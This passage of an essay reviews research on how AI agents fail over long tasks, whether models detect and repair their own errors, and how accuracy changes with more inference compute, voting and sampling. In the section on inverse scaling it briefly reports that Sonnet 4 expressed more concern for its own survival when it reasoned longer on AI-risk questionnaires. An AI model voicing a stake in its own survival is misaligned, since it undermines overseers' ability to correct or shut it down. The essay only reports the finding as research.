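| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.37 | Hilton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 79% | 70% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
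| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% | 11% |

For tasks longer than the horizon, Hilton's model closely matches a Weibull curve with κ at 0.6, although it doesn't assume that the risk of failure falls as the agent works. Hilton tested the model by checking how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It predicts a slope of 1 on a suitable scale, and METR's data gave slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for language models and 0.56 for people. He acknowledges that his model leaves out failures on the easier parts of a task, just as Ord's constant hazard leaves out recovery from small errors. Ord replied that he regarded his own model as a null hypothesis and expected another model to outperform it.

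The data are especially weak on high reliability. Ord reports that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit about equally well, but the Weibull's estimate of the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time, is one-twentieth as long. We therefore can't rely on either curve for this estimate.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a falling hazard, so a falling hazard does not prove that agents recover from their mistakes. Suppose that half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 2% per minute and the other half 0.2%. The average hazard starts at 1.1%. After 100 minutes, agents have failed most of the hard tasks, and the average among the remaining runs is under 0.5%, even though the hazard within each task has not changed. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that researchers cannot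 use the fitted curves to distinguish it from a fall in the hazard within each task.

The same ambiguity affects the estimate of blind spots. A 50% success rate could mean that an agent has an even chance on every task, or that it always completes half the tasks and never completes the others. Repeated attempts would help in the first case but not the second. One run per task cannot distinguish the two cases, but repeated runs of the same task can. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* also recommends repeated runs for measuring how the hazard changes within a task.

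## Can a model notice and correct its own mistakes?

The objection's fourth premise is that a model has the same blind spots when it checks its work as when it produces it. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well models correct their own mistakes, and the results depend heavily on which part of self-correction they test.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

To correct an error, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the step that caused it, and repair that step. Suppose a baker makes 8 trays of 12 rolls, sells 60 rolls, and packs the rest into bags of 6 with none left over. How many bags does she fill? A model writes:

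1. 8 × 12 = 86 rolls.
2. 86 − 60 = 26 rolls left.
3. 26 ÷ 6 = 4 bags, with 2 rolls left over.

The right answer is 6 bags. If the model rereads its work and marks it correct, it has failed to detect the mistake. If it notices the two spare rolls, which the problem rules out, but treats the subtraction as the mistake and changes 26 to 24, it has failed to locate the mistake. It then gets exactly 4 bags, with no spare rolls to show that the answer is still wrong. If it traces the mistake to the multiplication but recalculates 8 × 12 as 90, it has failed to repair the mistake. That leaves 30 rolls, which fill exactly 5 bags.

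If a model must detect, locate and repair an error to correct it, its chance of success is the product of its chances at each step. A model that detects 80% of its errors, locates 70% of those and repairs 90% of those will correct only about half. It can also skip detection and location if it solves the problem again from the start and happens to get the right answer.

In 2023 Huang and colleagues found that language models could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), summarizing this finding, notes that the attempts could even make answers worse. Tyen and colleagues later found that models could not locate their reasoning errors but could repair them when told which step was wrong. Both studies came before the first reasoning models.

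*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested error detection and repair separately. Four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters, none of them a reasoning model, solved mathematics problems and stated after each step how confident they were that everything so far was right. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solutions, found the first wrong step in 2,017 of their solutions. The models' average confidence at that step ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's confidence fell by at least 10 points at 8.7% of its errors, and the other three models' confidence fell that much at no more than 1.6% of theirs.

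Theron then changed the stated confidence at the wrong step to 10% and let the models continue. They reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than when the stated confidence was 95%. The models sometimes solved these problems anyway, so the repairs were within their ability. But when Theron set the confidence at a correct step to 10%, success fell by up to 22.8 points. If lowering confidence produces 20 more right answers per 100 wrong steps and 20 fewer per 100 correct steps, it helps only when more than half of the doubted steps are wrong. These models could barely tell their wrong steps from their correct ones, so they could not choose which steps to doubt that accurately.

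A model can also fail to correct a mistake after a tool has identified it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a model checks its web links with a tool and replaces the dead ones. GPT-5-nano, a small model, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of links were dead, compared with 0.6% for GPT-5.1.

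### Self-Correction Bench

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may lack the ability to fix it, or it may have the ability but not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by placing the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Everything else is identical, so any difference in the results comes from who appears to have written the error.

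Tsui used three sets of errors. The first has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as "C" for the letter that comes after A. The second has 1,313 school word problems with correct solutions, to each of which a language model added one mistake. The third has 448 solutions to harder math problems, with more realistic errors. The next table gives the average percentage of errors that 14 open, non-reasoning models corrected.

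| Error set | In the user's message | In the model's reply | In the model's reply, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| Word problems | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui summarises the difference as

gap = 1 − (success on the model's own errors) / (success on the user's errors),

which averaged 64.5%. Tsui's name for it is the Self-Correction Blind Spot, but it is narrower than the blind spots in the objection, because it counts errors that the model can fix when someone else seems to have made them. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, corrected 65.2% of the errors in the word problems when they came from the user and 1.9% when they were in its own reply.

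Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. On the word problems, success on the model's own errors rose to 80% with "Wait", about 61% with "But" and about 60% with "However". A higher token limit made almost no difference, because it can't help a model that never starts to reconsider. When Tsui raised the limit on the harder mathematics from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, no model's success on its own errors rose by more than 3.4 points.

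Tsui traces the gap to the examples developers use for fine-tuning. These are mostly polished answers, and few show a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections, and the gap shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model's success at correcting its own errors in the word problems rose from 1.9% to 36.3%, so it had apparently learned a general habit of reconsidering.

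In a second experiment, Tsui found a direction in the model's internal activations that distinguishes text in the user's role from text in the model's role. Shifting Llama's activations towards the user's role raised its success on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The word "Wait" barely moves the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly in another way. Tsui suggests that the model learned in pretraining that people often reconsider after writing such words.

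For reasoning models, including those trained with reinforcement learning, the gap was small, and sometimes they corrected their own errors slightly more often than a user's. DeepSeek R1 corrected 90.8% of the errors in its own replies, averaged over the three sets. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, corrected 56.7%, but adding "Wait" raised this to 90.2%. Some reasoning models produce the word without it being added. Alibaba's QwQ-32B began its continuation with "Wait" in about three-quarters of cases on both mathematics sets.

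### Unused ability and absent ability

"Wait" doesn't tell the model which step is wrong or what the right answer is, so a model that corrects an error after reading it already had the knowledge to locate and repair that error. Without the word, the model fails because it isn't using an ability it has, and developers can fix that far more easily than a missing ability. For example, Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without thinking on the same parameters, corrected 4.5% of its own errors without thinking and 89.4% with it.

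This weakens the fourth premise. The objection requires errors that a model would almost never correct by checking, but many errors that seemed to be of this kind in ordinary chat models were easy to correct once the model reconsidered its answer. More inference compute can help with these errors if training or a prompt makes the model use some of it to reconsider.

The evidence is weaker for detection than for the other two parts. Every item in Self-Correction Bench contains an error, so a prompt that makes a model doubt everything would score well. If a person adds "Wait" only after wrong answers, the person has already detected the error for the model. This matters because, in Theron's results, the same doubt that corrected wrong steps also made right ones wrong. When five models running without thinking reviewed their own answers in *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science problems,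 they improved 233 answers and made 342 worse.

Other experiments have found that models can locate and detect errors better than they usually do. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models write their reasoning as separate thoughts instead of continuous text, which made it easier for them to find the faulty step and resume from just before it. When a perfect verifier told the models which answers were wrong, accuracy improved by 20% to 40%. Without the verifier, the models also had to detect the errors themselves, and the method still did more good than harm.

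*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) searched for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120b find the errors in 140 faulty proofs. With a set of 12 prompts, the model correctly identified all but 3. No single prompt achieved this. The prompts were also chosen using these same proofs, so the model would probably do worse on new ones. Still, it was evidently able to recognise most of the errors it missed under an ordinary prompt.

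### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) proposes the Error Depth Hypothesis. Li gave three models 500 fairly complex school word problems and asked them to check and correct their wrong solutions.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Detected | Corrected after one check | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
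| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 60.8% |

DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate model but corrected the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. His explanation is that weaker models often make shallow arithmetic mistakes, which they can fix on a second look, while a stronger model's remaining errors come from misreading the problem or choosing the wrong method.

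The evidence for the paradox that stronger models are worse at correcting their own errors is thin. DeepSeek-Chat corrected 5 of its 30 errors after one check, and three more would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at 6% to 35% for DeepSeek-Chat and 20% to 34% for GPT-3.5. The difference after three rounds is too large to be chance, but each model was correcting a different set of errors. DeepSeek-Chat failed only on the problems that were hardest for it, and a few of its 30 "errors" may be mistakes in the answer key. To test whether stronger models are worse at correcting errors, a researcher would have to give all the models the same ones.

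The evidence for depth is weaker still, because the models classified their own errors. Misreadings and faulty logic made up 77% of DeepSeek-Chat's errors and 38% of GPT-3.5's, as the hypothesis predicts. But they also made up 63% of the errors by Claude 3 Haiku, which had the highest correction rate after one check. The percentages for DeepSeek-Chat (44, 33 and 22) cannot come from 30 errors, although they would fit 9. Li also states that every model did worse when given its own guess about where its error was, but his figures show DeepSeek-Chat improving from 5 corrections to 8.

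His most useful result is that a model can correct more of its mistakes than it detects. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected 29%, presumably because it solved some problems again without noticing a mistake. The hypothesis remains plausible, since as people improve, the mistakes they still make also tend to be their hardest ones. But all three models are old and none is a reasoning model, so the study is weak evidence of how far current systems can correct themselves.

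### A proposed mathematical cause

In July 2026 Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offered a mathematical explanation of the gap that Tsui had measured. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the network's internal state. A matrix J_t describes how step t changes the disturbance, and the product of these matrices over all the steps has a spectral radius ρ (the size of its largest eigenvalue). If ρ is below 1, the disturbance eventually dies away when the product is applied repeatedly. They claim that the gap exists exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word such as "Wait" activates correction when its strength κ satisfies

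κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

The formula fails in the cases it is supposed to explain. Petrova and Vejsiu put ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which makes the threshold about −0.13. Strength cannot be negative, so any word should work under the formula, but Tsui found clear differences even between "Wait" and "But". Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous when ρ is 1 or more. They illustrate the effect of "Wait" with ρ at 0.95, where, under their theory, there is no gap to close.

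A growing disturbance also doesn't mean that a model can't recognise the error. The paper's measurements are doubtful too. It reports an average gap of 64.5% before any correction method, supposedly for its own four text models, but this is exactly Tsui's average for 14 models, and the paper's separate figures for the four average about 36%. Tsui's explanation has much better support, because changing the training examples or the activations changed how often a model corrected itself.

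### Reasoning models and agents in 2026

Reasoning models check themselves often, but the checks vary in quality. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) distinguishes local checks, in which a model checks a recent step while still working, from global checks of a finished solution. Chains of thought contained an average of 19.1 local checks and 6.1 global ones. When a local check led a model to replace a step, the new step was more likely to be correct and more likely to contribute to a correct final answer. Most global checks restated the original answer, whether or not it was right.

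*FoE* (2026) reports a more pessimistic result, that reflection removed only a very small part of the errors in reasoning models' chains of thought. Shallow reflection tended to catch superficial errors and miss the underlying ones. This is compatible with the previous finding, because a model's corrections can be good even if it overlooks most of its errors. *FoE* also found that reflection became rarer and shallower in the solutions a model wrote after its first. That is a bad sign for very long runs, where much of the extra compute goes into these later solutions.

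Agents doing practical work also catch some of their mistakes and miss others. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time, but many wrong solutions passed the check, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Even so, accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first solution and the final one, and individual models gained between 14.6 and 36.5 points. Some of this gain comes from outside feedback, because an agent can run its program and see it fail.

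So the 2023 finding no longer describes the best systems, which do correct many of their own mistakes. They now start checks almost automatically. Their remaining failures are mostly in detecting and repairing mistakes, and reminding them to check will do little to help with either.

### Planted errors and natural errors

Most of the evidence that models have unused ability comes from planted errors, and whoever plants an error has to know the right answer. For instance, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave GPT-5 each question with its correct answer and asked it to write reasoning that ended in an arithmetic mistake. A model that can do the arithmetic has a fair chance of catching that mistake. Its own errors differ from planted ones because it made them while trying to get the answer right.

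Tsui also tested natural errors, which three small models had made in their own earlier work. Even when these errors were presented as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of questions. Qwen2.5-7B corrected 89.5% of the planted errors in the word problems when they came from the user, but only 6.4% of its own errors in a collection of mathematics problems. Some of those problems were at olympiad level, and without the two hardest groups it corrected 12.5%. Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of natural errors that a model has the knowledge to catch, since another prompt might have led it to catch more.

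There is also evidence that models are especially poor at recognising the kinds of errors they make themselves. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge answers to questions about medical images. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced that answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. If a judge accepts 30% of another model's wrong answers, these ratios imply that it would accept roughly 50% to 79% of comparable answers of its own. This directly supports the fourth premise, at least in a field where checking an answer often requires the same knowledge as producing it.

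Researchers need an answer key to identify even the natural errors in these studies. Open research questions may have no answer key, and researchers may share a misconception that the model learned from its training text. Nobody can plant a misconception they share or count how often a model misses it, so a high score on known errors doesn't show how often a model corrects shared ones.

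## What happens to accuracy when the same model thinks for longer?

If blind spots limit what inference compute can achieve, accuracy should level off as the same trained model gets more time on the same tasks. Comparing different models can't reveal this limit, because their training also differs.

### The usual gain and its cost

In 2024 OpenAI published a chart of o1's accuracy on the AIME. As the LessWrong post *Scaling inference* describes it, accuracy rose at a constant rate with the logarithm of inference compute:

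accuracy = a + b log₁₀ C.

Here C is the compute the model uses on each problem, a is a constant, and b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase in C.

*Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for running language models, cites more recent figures from DeepSeek. Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, while using about 2.5 times as many output tokens. If those two points lie on a straight line, b is about 23. Gaining another 9.2 points would then take another 2.5-fold increase in tokens, and a third gain of that size would take nearly 16 times the original number. The line would pass 100% at about 27 times the original number, so it has to flatten before then.

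Each equal gain in accuracy therefore takes more inference compute than the last, and the model uses that compute again for every new question, whereas a developer trains the model only once. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to make up the difference.

By AISI's figures, a task that takes a person an hour uses about 1,000 times as many tokens as one that takes a minute, so each minute of human work costs about 17 times as much to replace. These figures are only orders of magnitude, so the true multiple could easily be 5 or 50.

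A straight line on such a chart is also weak evidence of how well a model thinks. If a test had equal numbers of problems that a model guesses correctly once in 10 attempts, once in 100, once in 1,000 and so on, and a checker picked out the right guesses, each tenfold increase in attempts would let the model solve roughly one more group of problems. Its score would rise in a straight line even though it was only guessing. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that o1's published chart is hard to tell apart from one that brute force would produce. The essay suggests that o1 probably does better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

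### Which problems benefit

Results on individual problems can differ greatly from the average. Zhao and colleagues found that longer thinking barely helps on factual questions. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by how often a model could solve them and compared the model's shorter and longer answers to each one. Accuracy was high at almost any length on easy questions and low at every length on the hardest ones. On questions the model could sometimes solve, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of its correct answers, and both shorter and longer answers were less accurate.

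Accuracy stayed flat on the hardest questions, as the objection predicts, but blind spots are only one possible cause. The model might also lack a necessary fact, or need far more computation than any of the sampled answers used. The model chose the lengths in this comparison itself, so the comparison can't show what a hundred times as many tokens would do.

Evaluations with much larger budgets usually extend a run by means other than a longer chain of thought. McFadyen and colleagues gave models millions of tokens but limited each call to 16,000 reasoning tokens. Accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, their set of expert-knowledge questions, reportedly peaks at that budget. A long run consisted of many calls, and a summary replaced the earlier part of the text whenever the total passed 130,000 tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate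 what AI agents* reports a gain of around 22% on mathematics and academic questions from budgets of up to 5 million tokens. That is good evidence for long runs, but it doesn't show that accuracy keeps improving as a single unbroken chain gets longer.

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's extra thinking keeps up as problems get bigger. It used five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The models had to add up n numbers, check whether n brackets were properly nested, say whether a string of n binary digits had an even number of ones, or find the number at a given position in a list of n. There were 100 problems of each kind at each size, with n ranging from 2 to 500.

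The results fit an exponential decline:

P(correct) = p_∞ + (p_0 − p_∞) e^(−n/ν).

The chance of success starts near p_0 for tiny problems and falls towards p_∞ for huge ones. For a yes-or-no question, p_∞ may be 50%, the accuracy of guessing. The larger ν is, the more slowly the chance of success falls. On addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If p_0 is 100% and p_∞ is zero, the largest model would get a sum of 100 numbers right 76% of the time and a sum of 500 numbers right 25% of the time. The smallest model would get a sum of 100 numbers right only 2% of the time.

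The models wrote more on bigger problems. On the list task, doubling the length of the list made correct answers 43% to 48% longer. Accuracy still declined, and the decline has the same shape as LeCun's formula. For the largest model, the decline implies an uncorrected error rate of about 0.3% for each number added.

However, all five models imitate a system from early 2025, and any answer still unfinished after 75,000 tokens counted as wrong. In a somewhat different test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions at 80% accuracy, which suggests that ν can become much larger even if the shape stays the same.

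Newer models don't always think for longer on harder problems. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) asked models whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules, and varied the depth of the deduction. Accuracy fell as depth increased, especially for statements that did follow, because the models tended to answer that they didn't. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth and only slightly more on deeper problems. Kimi-K2.6 wrote the most at around depth 16 and less at greater depths. Qwen3.5 kept writing more as depth increased, but its deductions didn't necessarily improve. Where a model barely increased its thinking, we can learn little from its failures about whether more thinking would have helped.

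### Tasks on which longer thinking does harm

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which a model gets worse as it thinks for longer. They tested nine reasoning models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B; and DeepSeek R1. In the "controlled" set-up, they asked for more or less thinking through the prompt or the effort setting. In the "natural" set-up, they mentioned no budget, took five answers to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones.

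In the simplest tasks, the model read that it had, for instance, an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant material (distractors), and had to say how many fruits it had. The answer was always two. As Opus 4 thought for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors, and fell to about 80% with Python code. R1's accuracy didn't show a comparable fall on the mathematical version in the controlled set-up, but in the natural set-up, with five distractors, it dropped from 70% on the shortest answers to 30% on the longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier with mathematical distractors, perhaps because it wrote less, and more effort improved its accuracy with the Python ones.

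The chains of thought suggest that this happened because the models tried to use everything in the prompt. They often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distracting material and gave a wrong answer.

OpenAI's models had a different weakness. When the researchers framed the counting question as a famous paradox, o3 did better with more distractors in the prompt. They think the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 answered the trivial question instead of treating it as a difficult one. This explanation fits Ruthenis's account of models that retrieve the nearest template, but it is only a hypothesis about o3's reasoning.

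In another task, models predicted students' grades from other information about them. Several started from sensible assumptions, but the longer they thought, the more weight they gave to features that only seemed relevant. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. To test safety rather than accuracy, the researchers also gave the models questionnaires about AI risk. Sonnet 4 expressed more concern for its own survival when it reasoned for longer.

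These experiments show that extra thinking can introduce new errors, which is more than the objection needs, but they don't show how often this happens in useful work. The researchers designed the tasks to produce the effect, and they found no such decline in accuracy on four ordinary sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to school problems. A model that gets nearly all the counting questions right without thinking also has almost no room to improve. As the researchers point out, real prompts do often contain irrelevant material, such as loosely related documents from a search, but agents seldom have to answer such simple counting questions.

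### Does the length cause the errors?

The last of these tasks was the zebra puzzle, in which a solver combines clues to work out who lives where and owns what. In the natural set-up, longer answers were less accurate for most of the nine models. But in the controlled set-up, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini became more accurate with a larger budget, and five other models showed no clear trend.

These results are compatible if a model writes more when it gets into difficulty. Attempts that go badly then run longer, because the model keeps correcting itself and starting over. Long answers will be worse on average than short ones, even if stopping them early would make them worse still. Comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove this problem, because one attempt can go well and another badly.

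*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, 2026) provides direct evidence that a model's initial leaning towards an answer can trigger overthinking. When the experimenters inserted such a leaning, the amount of overthinking changed with it.

The same problem can make long thinking look better than it is. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how a model's values distort its numerical estimates, found that most models were less biased when they reasoned for longer. Claude Opus 4.7 showed this pattern on 8 of 9 questions. But most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on what the paper calls the "bad" side of a threshold. That starting point could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias, and the paper warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias. Experiments that set the reasoning budget are therefore better evidence than comparisons of answers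 where the model chose how long to reason.

### Repeated mistakes and scattered mistakes

Two models can have the same score and fail in very different ways. One gives the same wrong answer every time, and the other gives a different answer on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

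Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence here means the share of the error that comes from variance.

The table below shows this for three imaginary models on a question whose answer is 10. Each model gives its two answers equally often, and the error is the average squared distance from 10. The last column shows the error if a user averages four independent attempts.

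| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence | Error, average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% | 9 |
| 7 and 13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 2.25 |
| 10 and 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 5 |

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this formula to Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and software repairs scored by which unit tests the code passed. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers per question. Incoherence was higher on questions the models thought about for longer, but those questions were also harder.

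The researchers split the answers to each science question at the median length to remove the effect of difficulty. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. Software repairs with more actions showed the same pattern. The researchers did not identify the mechanism, but they note that random variation tends to build up over a long sequence unless something corrects it.

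The longer answers were no more accurate and were harder to predict, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on a single run. An agent's actions may also be irreversible, in which case nobody can rerun the task from the start and average the results. But the finding weakens the strict form of the objection, because repeated attempts can remove scattered errors. With o4-mini, averaging E answers cut the variance to about 1/E of its original size and left the bias unchanged.

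A blind spot counts as bias. A model that misreads a question the same way every time will still misread it after 32 attempts, and the average will be just as wrong. The ceiling therefore depends on how much bias remains after long thinking, which can't be worked out from incoherence alone. If the third model in the table improved so that it answered 9 and 13, its error would fall from 8 to 5, but its incoherence would rise from 50% to 80%. So longer thinking can make a model look like more of a "hot mess" by removing some of its systematic errors.

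Here too, setting a larger budget gave a different result from comparing answers of different natural lengths. Performance on the science questions improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think this is probably because models backtrack and correct themselves more. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long answers.

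### Biases that survive longer thinking

Researchers have most closely studied position bias here, the tendency to choose an answer because of its place in a list. *More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) found that within any reasoning model, position bias was greater on questions where the chain of thought was longer. The experiments covered 13 configurations, from small models to the full DeepSeek R1. According to a summary by the news site NeuronFeed, 12 of the 13 showed this relationship, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.41 after controlling for accuracy.

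Those correlations are fairly weak, and a model that is unsure may both think for longer and fall back on its preferred answer position. The researchers also tested this more directly by restarting models from different points in their own reasoning. TokenFeed, another news site, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model was more likely to abandon a correct answer for one in its preferred position when it restarted from a later point, with the rate rising from 16% to 32%. This is better evidence that the reasoning itself adds to the bias, at least in a small model.

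*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) compared four small models with and without an instruction to explain their reasoning before making an economic choice. The estimated position bias was larger with the instruction in all four. It rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 and changed direction for Qwen 3, from 0.31 to −1.14. By contrast, *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found less position bias in reasoning models than in others when the answer was in one of several documents. It compared different models, so the difference may come from training rather than from the thinking.

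Other biases seem to stay about the same. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) gave models short scenarios in two versions, one neutral and one designed to trigger a human-like cognitive bias, then raised the limit on their thinking for the same scenarios. The researchers counted the tokens each model actually used, since a model may not think for longer when the limit is raised. No model's bias reliably declined as it thought for longer.

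Position bias is easy to correct once someone knows about it. If a tester shuffles the options between attempts, a model that prefers option A will favor a different answer each time, so the bias becomes variance and averages out. Without shuffling, the bias remains, and voting can make it worse. Byerly and Khashabi (2026) found that taking the most common of several answers lowered accuracy on long documents because the attempts shared the same position errors. A misconception about the subject itself is harder to remove by shuffling, since nobody knows in advance which part of the question to change.

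### Thinking beyond the lengths used in training

A curve can flatten even without blind spots if the model can't make use of chains of thought longer than those it learned to use during reinforcement learning. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) uses the term "compute extrapolation" for gains that continue past the most compute the model used per task in training. For example, a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens per task extrapolates if it keeps improving up to a million.

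A single unusually long training task would distort this definition, so Tillman measures from a point N, chosen so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used N or less. This works only if the unusually long tasks used no more than 1% of the compute in total. If 100,000 tasks use 10^17 arithmetic operations each and one uses 10^21, that one task accounts for 9% of the compute, so N is 10^21. With a million ordinary tasks, its share would fall below 1% and N would be 10^17.

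Tillman describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. For the slope, he fits a curve f to the model's results below N and finds the number p for which performance at a larger amount of compute C equals

f(N) + p [f(C) − f(N)].

Suppose the fitted curve gives 60% accuracy at N and 80% at 100 times N. A model that scores 80% at 100 times N has a slope of 1, one that scores 70% has a slope of 0.5, and one still at 60% has a slope of zero. If the scores stopped rising at 20 times N, the ceiling would be 20.

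Tillman says there is fairly good evidence that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped improving at about the training limit. He thinks AI developers began to get past it only in the twelve months before his essay, and perhaps only in some fields. He expects many ceilings to be between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times N, or not to exist.

Published curves support part of this. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance eventually levelled off for models from every release period, but that newer models benefited from more tokens before reaching that point. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, scores on several benchmarks were still rising well beyond the usual budgets. Neither result establishes extrapolation, because developers may also have trained the newer models on longer tasks, which would raise N. Tillman's claim about recent models is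 plausible, but outsiders can't yet check it because, as he acknowledges, they don't know how much compute the training tasks used.

The distinction matters for the objection because the two kinds of ceiling need different remedies. A developer can train a model on longer runs if it levels off because it never practised them, but longer practice won't help a model that can't recognise its remaining mistakes unless something in training exposes them. Tillman expects high ceilings to be more likely where incremental progress is easy to recognise, as in mathematics and cybersecurity. He thinks extrapolation will spread to other fields as models get better at judging small differences in quality. A developer that knows N could begin to separate the two causes by running its model far past that point on tasks with and without a reliable check.

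## Can repeated sampling, verifiers and tools correct what one chain cannot?

A user can also spend inference compute on many separate attempts instead of one long chain. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the coverage is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of being correct, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt is correct) is 63% with 100 attempts and 99.3% with 500. More attempts can't help if a blind spot reduces the chance per attempt to zero, but they can if it only makes the right answer rare.

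This formula overestimates coverage if it uses a model's average success rate over problems that vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports actual coverage of 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Coverage reached 98% only with thousands of attempts at each problem.

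High coverage can also mean very little. A program that types random four-digit codes has a 99% chance of hitting the right one within about 46,000 tries. That is enough to open a lock, which shows when a code works, but it doesn't help someone who must give a single answer. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) traces pass@k to research on code generation, where a test suite can show which answer works. The mathematics problems had no such check. The model's most common answer was right on only about 43% of them, so for more than half of the problems the model had produced the right answer at least once but a vote did not select it.

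### Voting can make a wrong answer more certain

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 10%. The next table shows the chance that the right answer gets the most votes, with ties settled at random.

| Attempts | Right answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% |

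With 1,000 attempts, the shared wrong answer is almost certain to win the vote, and a user who assumes such a large vote is accurate will trust it.

Voting over repeated samples can pick the right answer even when most samples are wrong. If the right answer appears in 20% of samples and the other 80% are spread thinly over dozens of wrong answers, the right answer will be the most common one once enough samples are drawn.

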